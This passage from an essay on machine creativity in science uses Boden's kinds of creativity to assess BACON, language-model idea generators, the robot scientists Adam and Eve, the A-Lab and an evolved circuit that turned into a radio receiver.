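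Seventy-five people recruited online did the same tasks and scored far lower than the models. They found valid associations 22.1% of the time, analogies 32.9% of the time and blends 12.8% of the time. The models, by contrast, did better at associations than at analogies. Their broad knowledge probably explains much of this, since it should help them link two unrelated things through a long chain of facts. The models built their chains from named people and places, such as Galileo and London, while the people used everyday objects and feelings.

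However, the comparison is rough. The participants were not scientists, and a skipped item counted as zero. Language models also judged the answers. One of the researchers, who rated 60 of the items without seeing the verdicts, agreed with the majority of the judges 66% of the time. The model that checked facts was instructed to accept plausible but unverifiable statements, which may have favoured answers containing obscure, believable mistakes.

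The first part of Boden's claim, that computers lack the necessary store of knowledge, no longer holds. KOMBINE only partly tests the second part. It gives each model the two items to combine, whereas much of Swanson's work lay in deciding what to combine. A valid answer also need not be valuable, and a whale groomer drone, for example, has no obvious use. Because KOMBINE tests only combination, it cannot show whether combination is still harder for computers than exploration or transformation.

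### Does the method settle the kind of creativity?

Shahhosseini and colleagues sort methods for generating scientific ideas with language models into five families and match each family with the kind of creativity they expect it to produce.

| Family of methods | What it involves | Kind of creativity expected |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Giving the model relevant papers or facts | Combinational |
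| Prompting | Assigning roles, constraints or set steps | Mostly combinational, sometimes exploratory |
| Search and sampling | Producing many candidates, then comparing and refining them | Exploratory |
| Multi-agent systems | Having several agents debate and criticise ideas | Possibly transformational |
| Further training | Changing the model's parameters | Possibly closer to the higher kinds |

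They describe the matches as "tendencies rather than guaranteed outcomes", and they think that current methods mostly stay at the combinational or exploratory level. That caution is sensible, but the scheme has a more basic problem. All five families are ways of producing and selecting ideas, so in Wiggins's terms they mainly concern the search rules T and the value rules E. Whether an idea is transformational depends on R, the rules for what is permitted, and agents can debate which permitted hypothesis is best without questioning those rules.

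The scheme fits Co-Scientist badly. The system retrieves papers, uses a lot of computation to search through candidates, and has agents debate one another, so it belongs to at least three families, each with a different expected outcome. The same machinery produced its leukaemia proposals and its proposal about phage tails, so if only one of these is transformational, the machinery can't explain the difference.

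Conversely, different methods can lead to the same idea. A librarian with a card index, a model with a search tool and a panel of debating agents could each have proposed fish oil for Raynaud's disease. The proposal would have had the same relation to medicine's rules each time, just as Pappus's proof obeyed Euclid's rules no matter who or what produced it.

The experimental results that Shahhosseini and colleagues cite also don't show whether an idea broke a rule or was just a less obvious idea that the rules allowed. In a study of VirSci, whose agents brainstorm and criticise in teams, people rated its ideas 3.78 for novelty, against 3.10 to 3.22 for single-agent systems. GoAI, which searches a graph of connected research ideas, scored 3.83 for novelty, against 2.44 for plain prompting. These results are decent reasons to use teams and graphs, but either kind of idea could get a higher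 novelty score.

The choice of method can still affect which kind of creativity is more likely. A strict A–B–C search only links terms that are already in the literature, so it can't introduce a new concept. Prompts can encourage more than combination. One prompting scheme, Bit-Flip-Spark, has the model state a field's baseline assumption and then challenge it, which is very close to Boden's idea of changing a constraint, although according to the survey, prompting is likely to yield mostly combinations. Measuring how strong these tendencies are would require classifying the ideas without knowing which method produced them.

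### When a combination changes a space

A combination fills a gap if the field's rules already allowed it and nobody had tried it. It changes the space if people cannot accept it without adding, dropping or altering a defining rule. Treating Raynaud's disease with fish oil fills a gap, because a doctor could accept the idea and prescribe the oil without revising any belief about what diseases or treatments are.

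Boden's examples of combination include the solar-system model of the atom, in which electrons orbit a nucleus as planets orbit the sun. The analogy exposed a conflict with the physics of the time, under which an orbiting electron would radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once. In 1913 Niels Bohr changed the conceptual space by adding the rule that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and do not radiate while they stay in them. Physicists could then explain why hydrogen gives off light only at particular wavelengths, which they could not have learned from the analogy alone.

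Kekulé's story is similar, since he linked the idea of a snake to that of a molecule before he gave up the rule against rings. Such discoveries are both combinational and transformational, because they start with a combination that then leads to a change of rule.

The phage tails are a harder case. If microbiologists had treated it as a rule that an island takes tails only from phages in its own cell, then the right answer broke that rule. But this was a belief about where the tails came from, and the general account, in which islands make shells and take tails from phages, did not change. By Boden's standard, dropping the belief looks like a tweak. There is also no sign that Co-Scientist identified the restriction and rejected it. The system may have missed it, which would make its proposal a case of what Wiggins called productive aberration, in which a search finds something useful outside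 the accepted space. The Imperial group had already made any change to the field's rules through its own experiments.

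## BACON: exploring a space of numerical laws

BACON took a table of measurements and looked for a formula that fit the numbers. It needed very little knowledge compared with a program that searches for apt combinations, because its conceptual space was small enough to write down as a handful of rules. Pat Langley introduced it at Carnegie Mellon University in 1977, and over the following years he produced at least five more versions with Gary Bradshaw, Jan Zytkow and Herbert Simon. Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that scientific discovery is a form of ordinary problem solving.

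*The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) stated the aim of finding methods sufficient to make such discoveries, not of explaining the historical details. The group's book *Scientific Discovery* (1987) made the stronger claim that the programs described how scientists had worked. The programs do much better by the 1984 standard than by the 1987 one.

### Rules for finding a formula

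BACON's basic heuristics are short:

1. **Constant:** if a term has nearly the same value every time, propose that it always does.
2. **Linear:** if two terms fall on a straight line when plotted against each other, propose that line and record its slope and intercept.
3. **Increasing:** if two terms rise together, divide one by the other and examine the result.
4. **Decreasing:** if one term rises while another falls, multiply them and examine the result.

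Dividing two quantities that grow together cancels some of the growth. Multiplying two quantities that move in opposite directions offsets some of the change, so both steps tend to lead towards a constant. Langley and Zytkow (1988) point out in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* that BACON treats terms it has defined exactly like measured ones. It can therefore build ratios of products, products of ratios and so on.

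In Wiggins's terms, the membership rules R allow any law stating that a term built in this way is constant, or that two such terms are linearly related. The search rules T determine which terms BACON builds next, and the value rules E favour a close fit.

### Kepler's third law, step by step

Kepler's third law is that D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's average distance from the Sun and P is its period, the time it takes to go round once. BACON.1, the first version, found the law from numbers that the programmers had made up for three imaginary planets to fit it exactly.

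| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

- Neither D nor P is constant, and they don't lie on a straight line. They rise together, so the increasing rule fires and defines D/P.
- D/P falls as D rises. The decreasing rule fires and multiplies them, which gives D²/P.
- D²/P rises as D/P falls. The decreasing rule fires again and multiplies these two, which gives D³/P².
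- D³/P² is 1 for all three planets, so the constant rule fires and proposes the law.

The rules also allow other moves. After the second step, D²/P and D also rise together, but dividing D²/P by D only gives D/P again. Dividing D²/P by P gives D²/P², which falls as D rises, and multiplying D²/P² by D gives the same law in more steps.

Real measurements are less exact, so the constant rule needs a tolerance. The next table uses distances and periods from *How much longer?*, a teaching page at the University of Oregon. Distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods are in years.

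| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.540 | 29.46 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

The same rules fire in the same order, and the last column stays within about 0.2% of 1. (The constant is 1 only because of the choice of units.)

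In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, objects that any number of formulas fit the data for the three imaginary planets exactly, including P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5. He suspects that BACON.1 found Kepler's law because the programmers had set up its rules to find it.

He is right that three points prove very little, since a quadratic has three coefficients to adjust. But the two formulas are easy to tell apart using data from the real planets. His quadratic gives periods within about 1% for Jupiter and about 0.5% for Saturn, but slightly below zero for Mercury. The rules also worked on other problems. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that one version of BACON found forms of Kepler's law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and the ideal gas law. These laws all suit a program that multiplies, divides and fits straight lines,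 and the programmers presumably knew that when they chose the rules.

### Adding more variables

For a law with several variables, BACON changes one variable at a time and treats the constants it finds as data for the next level. In the ideal gas law example, Langley and colleagues gave BACON.6 the pressure P, the temperature T in degrees Celsius and the quantity N of a gas, and let it look up the volume V.

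With one unit of gas at 10 degrees, pressures of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 give volumes of 2.36, 1.18 and 0.78. Pressure times volume is therefore constant, at about 2,355. At 20 degrees the constant is about 2,438, and at 30 degrees it is about 2,521. Plotted against temperature, the three constants lie on a straight line with a slope of 8.32 and an intercept of about 2,271. Doubling the quantity of gas doubles both the slope and the intercept, and tripling it triples them. Combining the levels gives PV = 8.32N(T + 273).

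Langley and colleagues remark that BACON had in effect introduced the Kelvin scale, whose zero lies 273 degrees below Celsius zero. BACON had found a better zero point, but 273 is just the intercept divided by the slope, and BACON records an intercept for any straight line.

The source of R is especially easy to see in BACON.6, because the user supplies a list of possible forms, such as y = ax² + bx + c or sin(y) = ax + b. The program adjusts the coefficients until one form fits, instead of building ratios and products. Once a form has worked, the program tries only that form in similar cases. Langley and colleagues describe this as BACON redefining its own problem space, but it is better described as a change in T, because the other forms are still legitimate laws that BACON has stopped trying. Dropping them makes no new law possible, so this is not transformation in Boden's sense.

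### Intrinsic properties

Some variables have names, such as "mercury", as their values, and BACON can't do arithmetic with names. Later versions such as BACON.4 dealt with this by inventing a number for each name, called an intrinsic property.

The standard example is Joseph Black's law for the final temperature, T_f, of two liquids after mixing:

T_f = (c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂) / (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the masses and T₁ and T₂ the starting temperatures. The other two numbers, c₁ and c₂, are the specific heats of the liquids, which express how much heat it takes to warm a given mass of each. BACON's data included the masses, the temperatures and the names of the liquids, but no specific heats. Langley and Zytkow describe how it found them:

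1. With water in both containers, the specific heats cancel out, and BACON finds a law that uses only masses and temperatures.
2. It replaces the water in the second container with mercury, then with alcohol. Several slopes in its law change.
3. It gives each liquid a number, copied from one of those slopes. This explains nothing yet, because the number can only predict the slope it came from.
4. It finds that the same numbers are also linearly related to two other slopes. Nothing in the way it chose the numbers guaranteed this.
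5. It puts mercury in the first container and repeats the experiments. The old numbers fit the new slopes too, so BACON stops treating them as valid only for mixtures with water. It can then use them for the liquid in either container.

Suppose we mix equal masses of two liquids, one at 20 degrees and the other at 60. Water mixed with water reaches 40 degrees. Cold water mixed with hot mercury reaches only 21.3, and cold water mixed with hot alcohol reaches 32.5. If water has a specific heat of 1, these results give 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for alcohol, the values that Langley and Zytkow quote. The law then predicts that cold mercury mixed with hot alcohol will reach 57.3 degrees, although no earlier mixture contained both.

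### Does specific heat add a dimension?

Specific heat adds a column to the table of data, which can be used to predict the results of new experiments. But Boden uses "dimension" to mean a defining rule, and BACON added no such rule. Its programmers had already given it the rule that a number may be attached to a name, so a law containing such numbers was allowed before the first experiment. BACON worked out the numbers and whether they held in other mixtures. Langley and Zytkow say that defining new terms can be viewed as a simple form of representation change, though they choose not to emphasise this.

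A scientist who had no idea that substances might differ in this way would have had to change R to reach this law. The written law would be the same either way, as with Pappus's proof.

The programmers did change R from one version of the program to the next. BACON could state Black's law for two different liquids only after they added intrinsic properties. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, added another kind of law by looking for the limits within which a formula holds. BACON could not discover that Black's law fails when a liquid freezes or boils.

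In one run, FAHRENHEIT mixed 0.1 kg of water at 30 degrees with 5 kg of mercury. It found that the final temperature was 0.624 times the mercury's initial temperature plus 11.28. It then raised the mercury's initial temperature in steps, doubling the step each time until the formula failed, and narrowed down the limit by repeatedly halving the interval. It found the lower limit in the same way. The formula held for mercury between −18 and 142 degrees. At those limits, it gives final temperatures of almost exactly 0 and 100 degrees, so the program had located the freezing and boiling points of water without a concept of either. Zytkow had supplied the idea that a law has limits, so he deserves the credit for the change in R.

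People can also give the program more of the theory, which leaves it less to find. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon describe a different way of reaching Black's law that uses conservation and distinguishes quantities that add up when bodies are joined, like mass, from those that don't, like temperature.

### BACON's relatives and Boden's verdict

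The same group built three programs for chemistry. GLAUBER started from facts about particular substances, such as that hydrochloric acid tastes sour and that it reacts with sodium hydroxide to form sodium chloride. It picked out the substance that appeared in the most facts of the same form, grouped the substances that played matching roles in those facts, and repeated the process on the resulting classes. This led it to the law that acids react with alkalis to form salts. STAHL worked out the components of substances from their reactions. Its rules were sensible, but they led it to reproduce the reasoning behind the false theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. DALTON built models of molecules, trying simple ones first and assuming that a reaction conserves its ingredients.

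Boden judged that all four programs explored their conceptual spaces but could not fundamentally change them. She called their P-creativity shallow because their discoveries stayed close to the data and they could not identify what was relevant on their own. For example, BACON rediscovered Archimedes' principle only after somebody told it that objects can be immersed in a known volume of liquid and the new volume measured. Even so, in 2009 Boden cited the group's work in physics as one of the successes of exploration by computer.

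The details of BACON support her classification. Its programmers set R, T and E, and the program changed at most its own search.

### Who supplied the question?

Others thought even this gave BACON too much credit. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, writing with David Chalmers and Robert French, argued in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that the programmers had done the hard part by choosing how to represent the problem. Kepler would hardly have needed years to find his law if someone had given him a short list of distances and periods and told him to look for a formula. The sociologist Harry Collins similarly objected in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that people had to decide which measurements mattered and which differences to ignore as error, and that BACON's programmers already knew the answer when they made those decisions.

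Heeffer supports this with details from the programs' data. BACON.3 used data on real planets, but instead of a period it received each planet's angle around the Sun at different times, measured against a fixed star. Astronomers on Earth can't observe that angle directly. They calculate it by assuming that the planets go round the Sun, so the data given to BACON.3 already included the answer to a central question in the astronomy of Kepler's time.

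A worse case is the law of refraction, under which the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction stay in a fixed ratio when light passes from one substance into another. BACON.4 had no rule for trying sines, so its programmers told it to use them, and it then only had to divide one column by another. In the table as Heeffer reproduces it, three of the supposed sines are greater than 1, which is impossible for a real angle, but BACON treated them simply as numbers.

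Ptolemy's refraction data, from the second century, remained the standard for centuries. In his table for light entering water, as the angle of incidence increases in ten-degree steps, the angle of refraction increases by 7.5 degrees, then 7, then 6.5, and so on. Raw measurements are unlikely to be so regular, and Heeffer concludes that somebody adjusted them to fit an expected pattern. A program searching that table for a formula would have found a quadratic and missed the sine law. Kepler noticed the same kind of smoothing in a later version of the table. He searched for the law by drawing a diagram of the light ray and testing one ratio of lengths after another, but he never tried the right one.

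Langley, Simon and their colleagues had already conceded part of the objection in 1984. They wrote that the programmer provides BACON's relevant variables and that a deeper account of discovery would have to explain where those variables come from. They proposed to study the other parts of scientific work, so that one program's output could become another's input. According to Heeffer, they estimated in their 1987 book that scientists spend only 1 to 10 percent of their time finding laws in data. On this view, choosing variables is another search, which a different program could carry out. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni later took a step in this direction with KEKADA, which chose its next experiment in response to surprising results, though it too started with a good deal of chemical knowledge.

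Simon also tested whether people reason as BACON does, though not as a reply to these critics. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people Kepler's distances and periods without saying what the numbers represented. Four found the law, and a fifth came very close. Their heuristics resembled BACON's.

This is good evidence that BACON's rules are a realistic model of how people look for formulas, but it also supports the critics' case. Four of the 14 people found the law once they had the right two columns, so finding the formula was probably not the hard part of the discovery. Kepler had worked on the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe for seventeen years when he found the law in 1618. He first thought of it on 8 March, rejected it after a mistaken calculation, and came back to it on 15 May.

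The objection therefore weakens the claim that BACON explains how Kepler made his discovery. It does less to weaken the claim that BACON explored, because a program can explore a space that somebody else defined. BACON also had a limited ability to choose among variables. Langley reports that BACON.3 could identify and ignore irrelevant ones. It couldn't, however, propose new variables to measure.

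### Symbolic regression

Automatic search for formulas is now called symbolic regression. Many symbolic regression programs evolve a population of formulas by changing pieces at random, swapping pieces between formulas, and keeping those that fit the data without becoming too long. They can search far larger spaces than BACON could, but the user normally still sets R by choosing the columns of data and the permitted operations, such as addition or sine.

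Language models can guide this search. In *LLM-SR* (2025), Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues give a model a description of the problem and its variables. The model writes possible formulas as short computer programs, with blanks for the constants. A separate routine finds the constants that best fit the data, and the best formulas go into the next prompt as examples. The model's knowledge of science improves T, because the model can start with formulas that make physical sense. But the model is also given the variables and their meanings, which is more help than BACON had.

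That knowledge also makes success harder to interpret, since a language model may remember a famous law. *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a benchmark from a related group, was designed to reduce this problem by rewriting some known equations in unfamiliar forms and adding invented terms to others. The best system tested recovered the right formula 31.5% of the time. The tests used models that are now well out of date, so the figure is weak evidence of current ability, but it shows that success on textbook laws had been a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones.

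*AI-Newton* (2025), by Fang, Jian and colleagues, comes closer to choosing its own variables. The program receives noisy data from simulated mechanics experiments, mainly the positions of objects over time, and defines further quantities for itself. It uses these to reach Newton's second law and the conservation of energy. Some of them are numbers attached to particular objects, much like BACON's specific heats. But the researchers supplied the list of experiments and a language for defining concepts, so the new quantities are again of a kind the program's rules already allowed.

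Chen, Huang and colleagues supplied even less in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022). Their program received only video of moving objects, with no list of quantities. It estimated how many variables it needed to predict the motion, then produced values for them. For a double pendulum, in which one swinging arm hangs from another, it estimated about 4.7, while physicists use four: two angles and two speeds. The program chose its own variables, though people had chosen what to film. The researchers could match some of the variables to the angles of the arms but could not interpret the others, so it is hard to tell whether the program had found a new way of describing a pendulum or had only recombined the usual variables.

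## Robot scientists and the evolved radio: what contact with the physical world adds

BACON and similar programs analysed measurements that people had chosen to make. A robot scientist chooses its own experiments, runs them with laboratory machinery and uses the results to decide what to test next. An experiment can show that one of the robot's hypotheses is wrong, but the robot also needs a way to form a better one, which may lie outside the space of hypotheses its programmers gave it.

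### How Adam worked

Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built a robot scientist called Adam to study baker's yeast. A yeast cell turns one chemical into another through a long chain of reactions, most of which depend on an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction. Each enzyme is the product of a gene, which is said to encode it. Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them, and Adam's job was to find those genes. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, call these enzymes "locally orphan enzymes".

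The group's *Supporting Online Material* for its 2009 results describes how Adam did this:

1. It started from a logical model of yeast metabolism that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. It listed the reactions whose enzyme had no known gene, and kept those that a cell should need for normal growth.
2. For each enzyme, it looked up genes that encode it in other organisms. It then searched yeast for genes with similar sequences and proposed that these encode the missing enzyme.
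3. It chose a chemical from its stock that lies within two reactions of the enzyme. If the hypothesis is right, adding this chemical should affect yeast that lacks the gene differently from ordinary yeast.
4. Its robots filled a plate of 96 small wells with ordinary yeast and yeast lacking the gene, each with and without the added chemical. That gave 24 copies of each combination. A plate reader measured how cloudy each well became, which shows how much the yeast had grown.
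5. It fitted growth curves to the readings and tested whether the two strains really responded differently.
6. Confirmed results could go back into the model, and the cycle could begin again.

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier version that did only part of this automatically. That version had to work out which enzymes certain deleted genes encoded, in a part of yeast metabolism that biologists already understood. It formed its hypotheses by logic alone, which proved too slow for a model of the whole metabolism. Adam later repeated the task with full automation and did slightly better. These results were rediscoveries, so they were at most P-creative, but the orphan enzymes gave Adam a chance to find something new.

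### What Adam found

One of the orphans was an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s, partly because a drug that blocked it might kill fungi without harming animals, but they had never settled which genes encode it. Adam's database contained only one gene for the enzyme, from the rat. Three yeast genes resembled it, so Adam formed three hypotheses. It grew three yeast strains, each lacking one of the genes, with three chemicals from the lysine pathway, and the results fitted all three hypotheses.

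Growth is only indirect evidence, so the researchers purified the three proteins and tested them by hand. All three carried out the reaction. One public database already linked the first gene to the enzyme. The other two links were new, though the researchers described one of them as only probable.

Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and tested every one. Sparkes and colleagues count 12 as new and confirmed. Of the other eight, two had weak experimental support and one was probably wrong. The remaining five passed the test, but other scientists had already published good evidence for them, which was missing from Adam's database. These five were a useful check, because Adam had reached the right answers without being given them.

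The researchers tested only three hypotheses directly on purified proteins, and one of those was already in the literature. Direct tests therefore support only two of the 12 new results, and the evidence for the other ten comes from growth measurements.

Biologists had probably missed these genes because 14 of the 20 have close relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome. If a cell loses one gene, a related gene can perform much of its function, so growth hardly changes. Adam made over 6.6 million measurements, which helped it detect such small differences. King's group accepted that Adam's findings were modest, but they were new knowledge about nature, unlike nearly everything BACON produced.

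### A hypothesis Adam could not form

Adam's probable mistake was to propose that a gene called BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Adam tested 11 chemicals that should affect yeast lacking this enzyme differently from ordinary yeast, and all 11 did. By Adam's standards, this was one of its best-supported results.

But other biologists had good evidence that BCY1 encodes part of a protein that switches other enzymes on and off. Losing such a control could disturb growth in many ways and might explain everything Adam observed. The gene could conceivably have both functions. Adam could not compare the two explanations, because its model contained no control mechanisms.

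Every hypothesis of this type had the form "gene X encodes enzyme class Y". Sparkes and colleagues give the example encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'), which has one slot for a gene and one for a class of enzyme. Experimental results could lead Adam to reject such a statement or try another gene in the first slot, but not to write "gene X controls enzyme Y". A failed search might have suggested that the rules needed changing, but this one had apparently succeeded, and more growth experiments of the same kind might only have strengthened the wrong conclusion.

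Adam's data also contained a surprising result that did not fit this form. In another study, the researchers reused the growth measurements Adam had collected to answer a question they had to think of themselves. They found that most strains with a missing gene grew slightly faster than ordinary yeast, which cast doubt on the common assumption that yeast has evolved to grow as fast as possible.

The four sorting questions have fairly clear answers for Adam. People set the membership rules R by deciding what form a hypothesis could take. They also set the search rules T, which Adam used to look for similar genes, and the value rules E, which required a reliable difference in growth. The University of Cambridge reports that two of its biologists helped build the model of metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments. Adam could add facts to its model, which changed what it searched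 for next, but it did not change R, T or E. It was an explorer, and a better one than BACON because it gathered its own evidence.

Sparkes and colleagues acknowledge that Adam falls short of human expectations for innovative thought. They propose a richer model with better reasoning. That would probably prevent the BCY1 mistake, but if programmers add the idea of a control gene themselves, then they, rather than the program, have changed R, as BACON's programmers did when they added intrinsic properties.

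### Eve and Genesis

King's next robot, Eve, looked for drugs. Sparkes and colleagues describe the plan as it stood in 2010. Eve would test compounds from a library of 14,400 until it had enough "hits", then retest those hits to confirm them. It would learn from the confirmed hits which features of a molecule go with activity, and use this to choose the next compounds. This would save time because Eve would not have to test the whole library.

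In 2018, researchers working with Eve reported that triclosan, an ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme called DHFR in malaria parasites. Scientists already knew that it could block a different malaria enzyme. The result could be useful, but the idea that a particular compound blocks a particular enzyme was an ordinary kind of hypothesis in drug research, much like Swanson's proposal about fish oil.

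*Genesis* (Tiukova and colleagues, 2024) describes the development of a third, more ambitious robot, also called Genesis, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The group planned to use a thousand tiny, computer-controlled vessels for growing cells, and to run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. Genesis is meant to correct large models of how a cell works, and the group created a standard vocabulary for describing the corrections. It could therefore revise far more of its model than Adam could, but people have defined the kinds of revision beforehand, so Bundy's point about searching among rule sets applies here too.

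### Did the A-Lab make anything new?

A robot may also misidentify what it has made. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California mixes powders, heats them and uses X-rays to identify the product. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

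People had chosen the targets from calculations that predicted which compounds would be stable. Programs trained on published papers suggested the recipes, and if a recipe failed, another program used the results to choose a different one. The A-Lab could thus change recipes during a run, but each recipe was for a compound already on its list.

Leeman and colleagues replied in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions had neglected disorder. For example, a calculation might predict a new crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regularly arranged positions. In the real powder, atoms of the two metals may be mixed at random over the same positions, and chemists may have known that mixture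 for decades. Leeman and colleagues thought this probably explained about two thirds of the claimed successes.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the machinery, but not of the claim of 41 new materials, which depends on identifying the products correctly.

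The dispute resembles the BCY1 case. Adam's model left out control genes and the A-Lab's predictions left out disordered crystals, so each program lacked a rival hypothesis, and a favourable measurement seemed to confirm the one it had. The argument was only about whether the A-Lab's results were H-creative, since nobody claimed that it had changed the rules of chemistry.

### Self-driving laboratories now

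Researchers now call such systems self-driving laboratories, and some use language models to plan the work. Zhang and colleagues at MIT described one of these, CRESt, in *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (2025). CRESt draws on published papers, experimental results and comments from researchers. It explored more than 900 chemical compositions in three months and found an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst that delivered 9.3 times the power density per dollar of pure palladium.

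In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best result.

These are impressive searches for better recipes. People chose the ingredients, the instruments and the measure of success, which was power per dollar or the cost of a protein. The systems chose new mixtures to try as results came in, which is exploration in Boden's sense.

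Language models remove one of Adam's limits. A model that writes in English can propose that a gene controls an enzyme without anyone adding a new kind of logical statement. But the laboratory still needs a way to test the idea. If its only instrument measures cloudiness, it will have trouble telling a control gene from a gene for an enzyme, even if the model describes the difference well.

### Can a program gain a new sense?

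The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee and the neuroscientist Peter Cariani argued that there is a deeper limit. Boden explains their argument using the example of the first light sensor.

Once an animal has a crude light sensor, evolution can improve it, and a program can imitate this by mutating a simple vision system and keeping the better versions. But before the first sensor existed, light did not affect the animal's behavior. Then a mutation happened to make its body sensitive to light. Pattee and Cariani held that nothing like this can happen inside a program, because a fundamentally new capacity requires a physical process that nobody has specified. The programmer has already decided what kinds of data the program receives, and if these do not include light, no amount of mutation will produce an eye.

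*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) explains Cariani's view by comparing a system's basic elements to letters of the alphabet. A system that learns can form new words from the letters it has, while a more flexible system can add letters. Cariani calls forming new words combinatoric emergence and adding letters creative emergence, a distinction he also draws in *Emergence of new signal-primitives in neural systems* (1997).

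Their example of a fixed alphabet is the Khepera, a small research robot with 16 sensor readings, each with 1,024 possible values, and two wheels, each with 81 possible speeds. That gives about 10⁵² combinations. The robot could learn for longer than the universe has existed without trying them all, and none of them would let it detect sound.

The argument is convincing about sensors, but it does not rule out transformational creativity as Boden defines it. Kekulé needed no new sense to think of the benzene ring, and in Cariani's terms a ring of carbon atoms is a new word made of old letters. The idea changed a rule about which structures chemists would accept. A program can also delete a rule without gaining a new sensor.

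Cariani might answer that new ideas in a brain do depend on new letters, since he suggests that networks of neurons can create new kinds of signal. But that is a claim about how brains work, and he would still have to show that a change of rule is impossible without new kinds of signal. Adam could have stated the correct hypothesis about BCY1 if a programmer had added one more kind of statement, so its trouble there did not come from a missing sense either.

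### The circuit that became a radio

Boden thought that Pattee and Cariani were right about pure simulations and wrong about AI in general. Her counterexample came from the University of Sussex, where Paul Layzell was using a genetic algorithm to design electronic circuits. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes the experiment.

Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly, that would run at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, which stores charge, but he wanted to avoid using one. He connected ten transistors through a board of about 1,500 electronic switches. The genetic algorithm chose which switches to close, and each choice became a physical circuit in under a thousandth of a second. A computer measured the circuit's output, scored it and bred the next generation from the higher-scoring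 circuits.

An oscillator made of transistors is very unlikely to appear by chance. In early trials that rewarded only oscillation, the algorithm had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even if it was just noise. For signals above 60 cycles a second, the score was:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency is higher for steadier signals. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target. A perfectly steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second scores 25,000k in addition to a, and one at 20,000 scores 20,000k. A signal that varies between 10,000 and 20,000 has a ratio of 0.5, so it loses half of this part of its score.

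Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but the researchers found with an oscilloscope that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers rather than oscillating. The signals stayed steady enough to score well during the test, which lasted two-thousandths of a second.

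The metal tracks on the circuit board, joined to an open switch that let almost no current through, served as the radio receiver's aerial. When somebody put a hand near one of the circuits that did not oscillate, its output voltage rose. Layzell had not included radio waves in the experiment, and had intended the tracks only to connect the parts.

Boden's version adds that the radio depended on the order in which the switches were set and on a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in nearby. In Bird and Layzell's account, those details belong to different circuits, which actually oscillated. Some of them stopped when someone unplugged the soldering iron. With the iron off, they would oscillate again only if the algorithm rebuilt them by setting the switches in the original order. The mix-up does not harm Boden's argument, since the radio still used physical effects that its designers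 had not planned for.

Boden says the radio refutes Pattee and Cariani, but Bird and Layzell treat it as support for Cariani. They conclude that simulating the evolution of a new sensor is practically impossible, because programmers simulate only the influences they think of. Both readings are defensible. A computer ran the search, so the radio refutes the claim that AI can never produce a new sensor, but the new sensitivity came from the hardware, as Pattee and Cariani said it must.

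### Does an accident count?

Whether the radio counts as transformational creativity depends on how we define the space. If the space is all possible switch settings, the radio was in it from the start, and the genetic algorithm only found it. The algorithm never changed the list of switches, the way it mutated their settings, or the scoring formula.

Electronic engineers work in a different space. They give each component a fixed job and try to shield circuits from stray signals, so an "oscillator" that picks up its signal from a computer across the room breaks their rules. Wiggins called this kind of rule-breaking aberration. The algorithm was capable of it because nobody had given it the rules.

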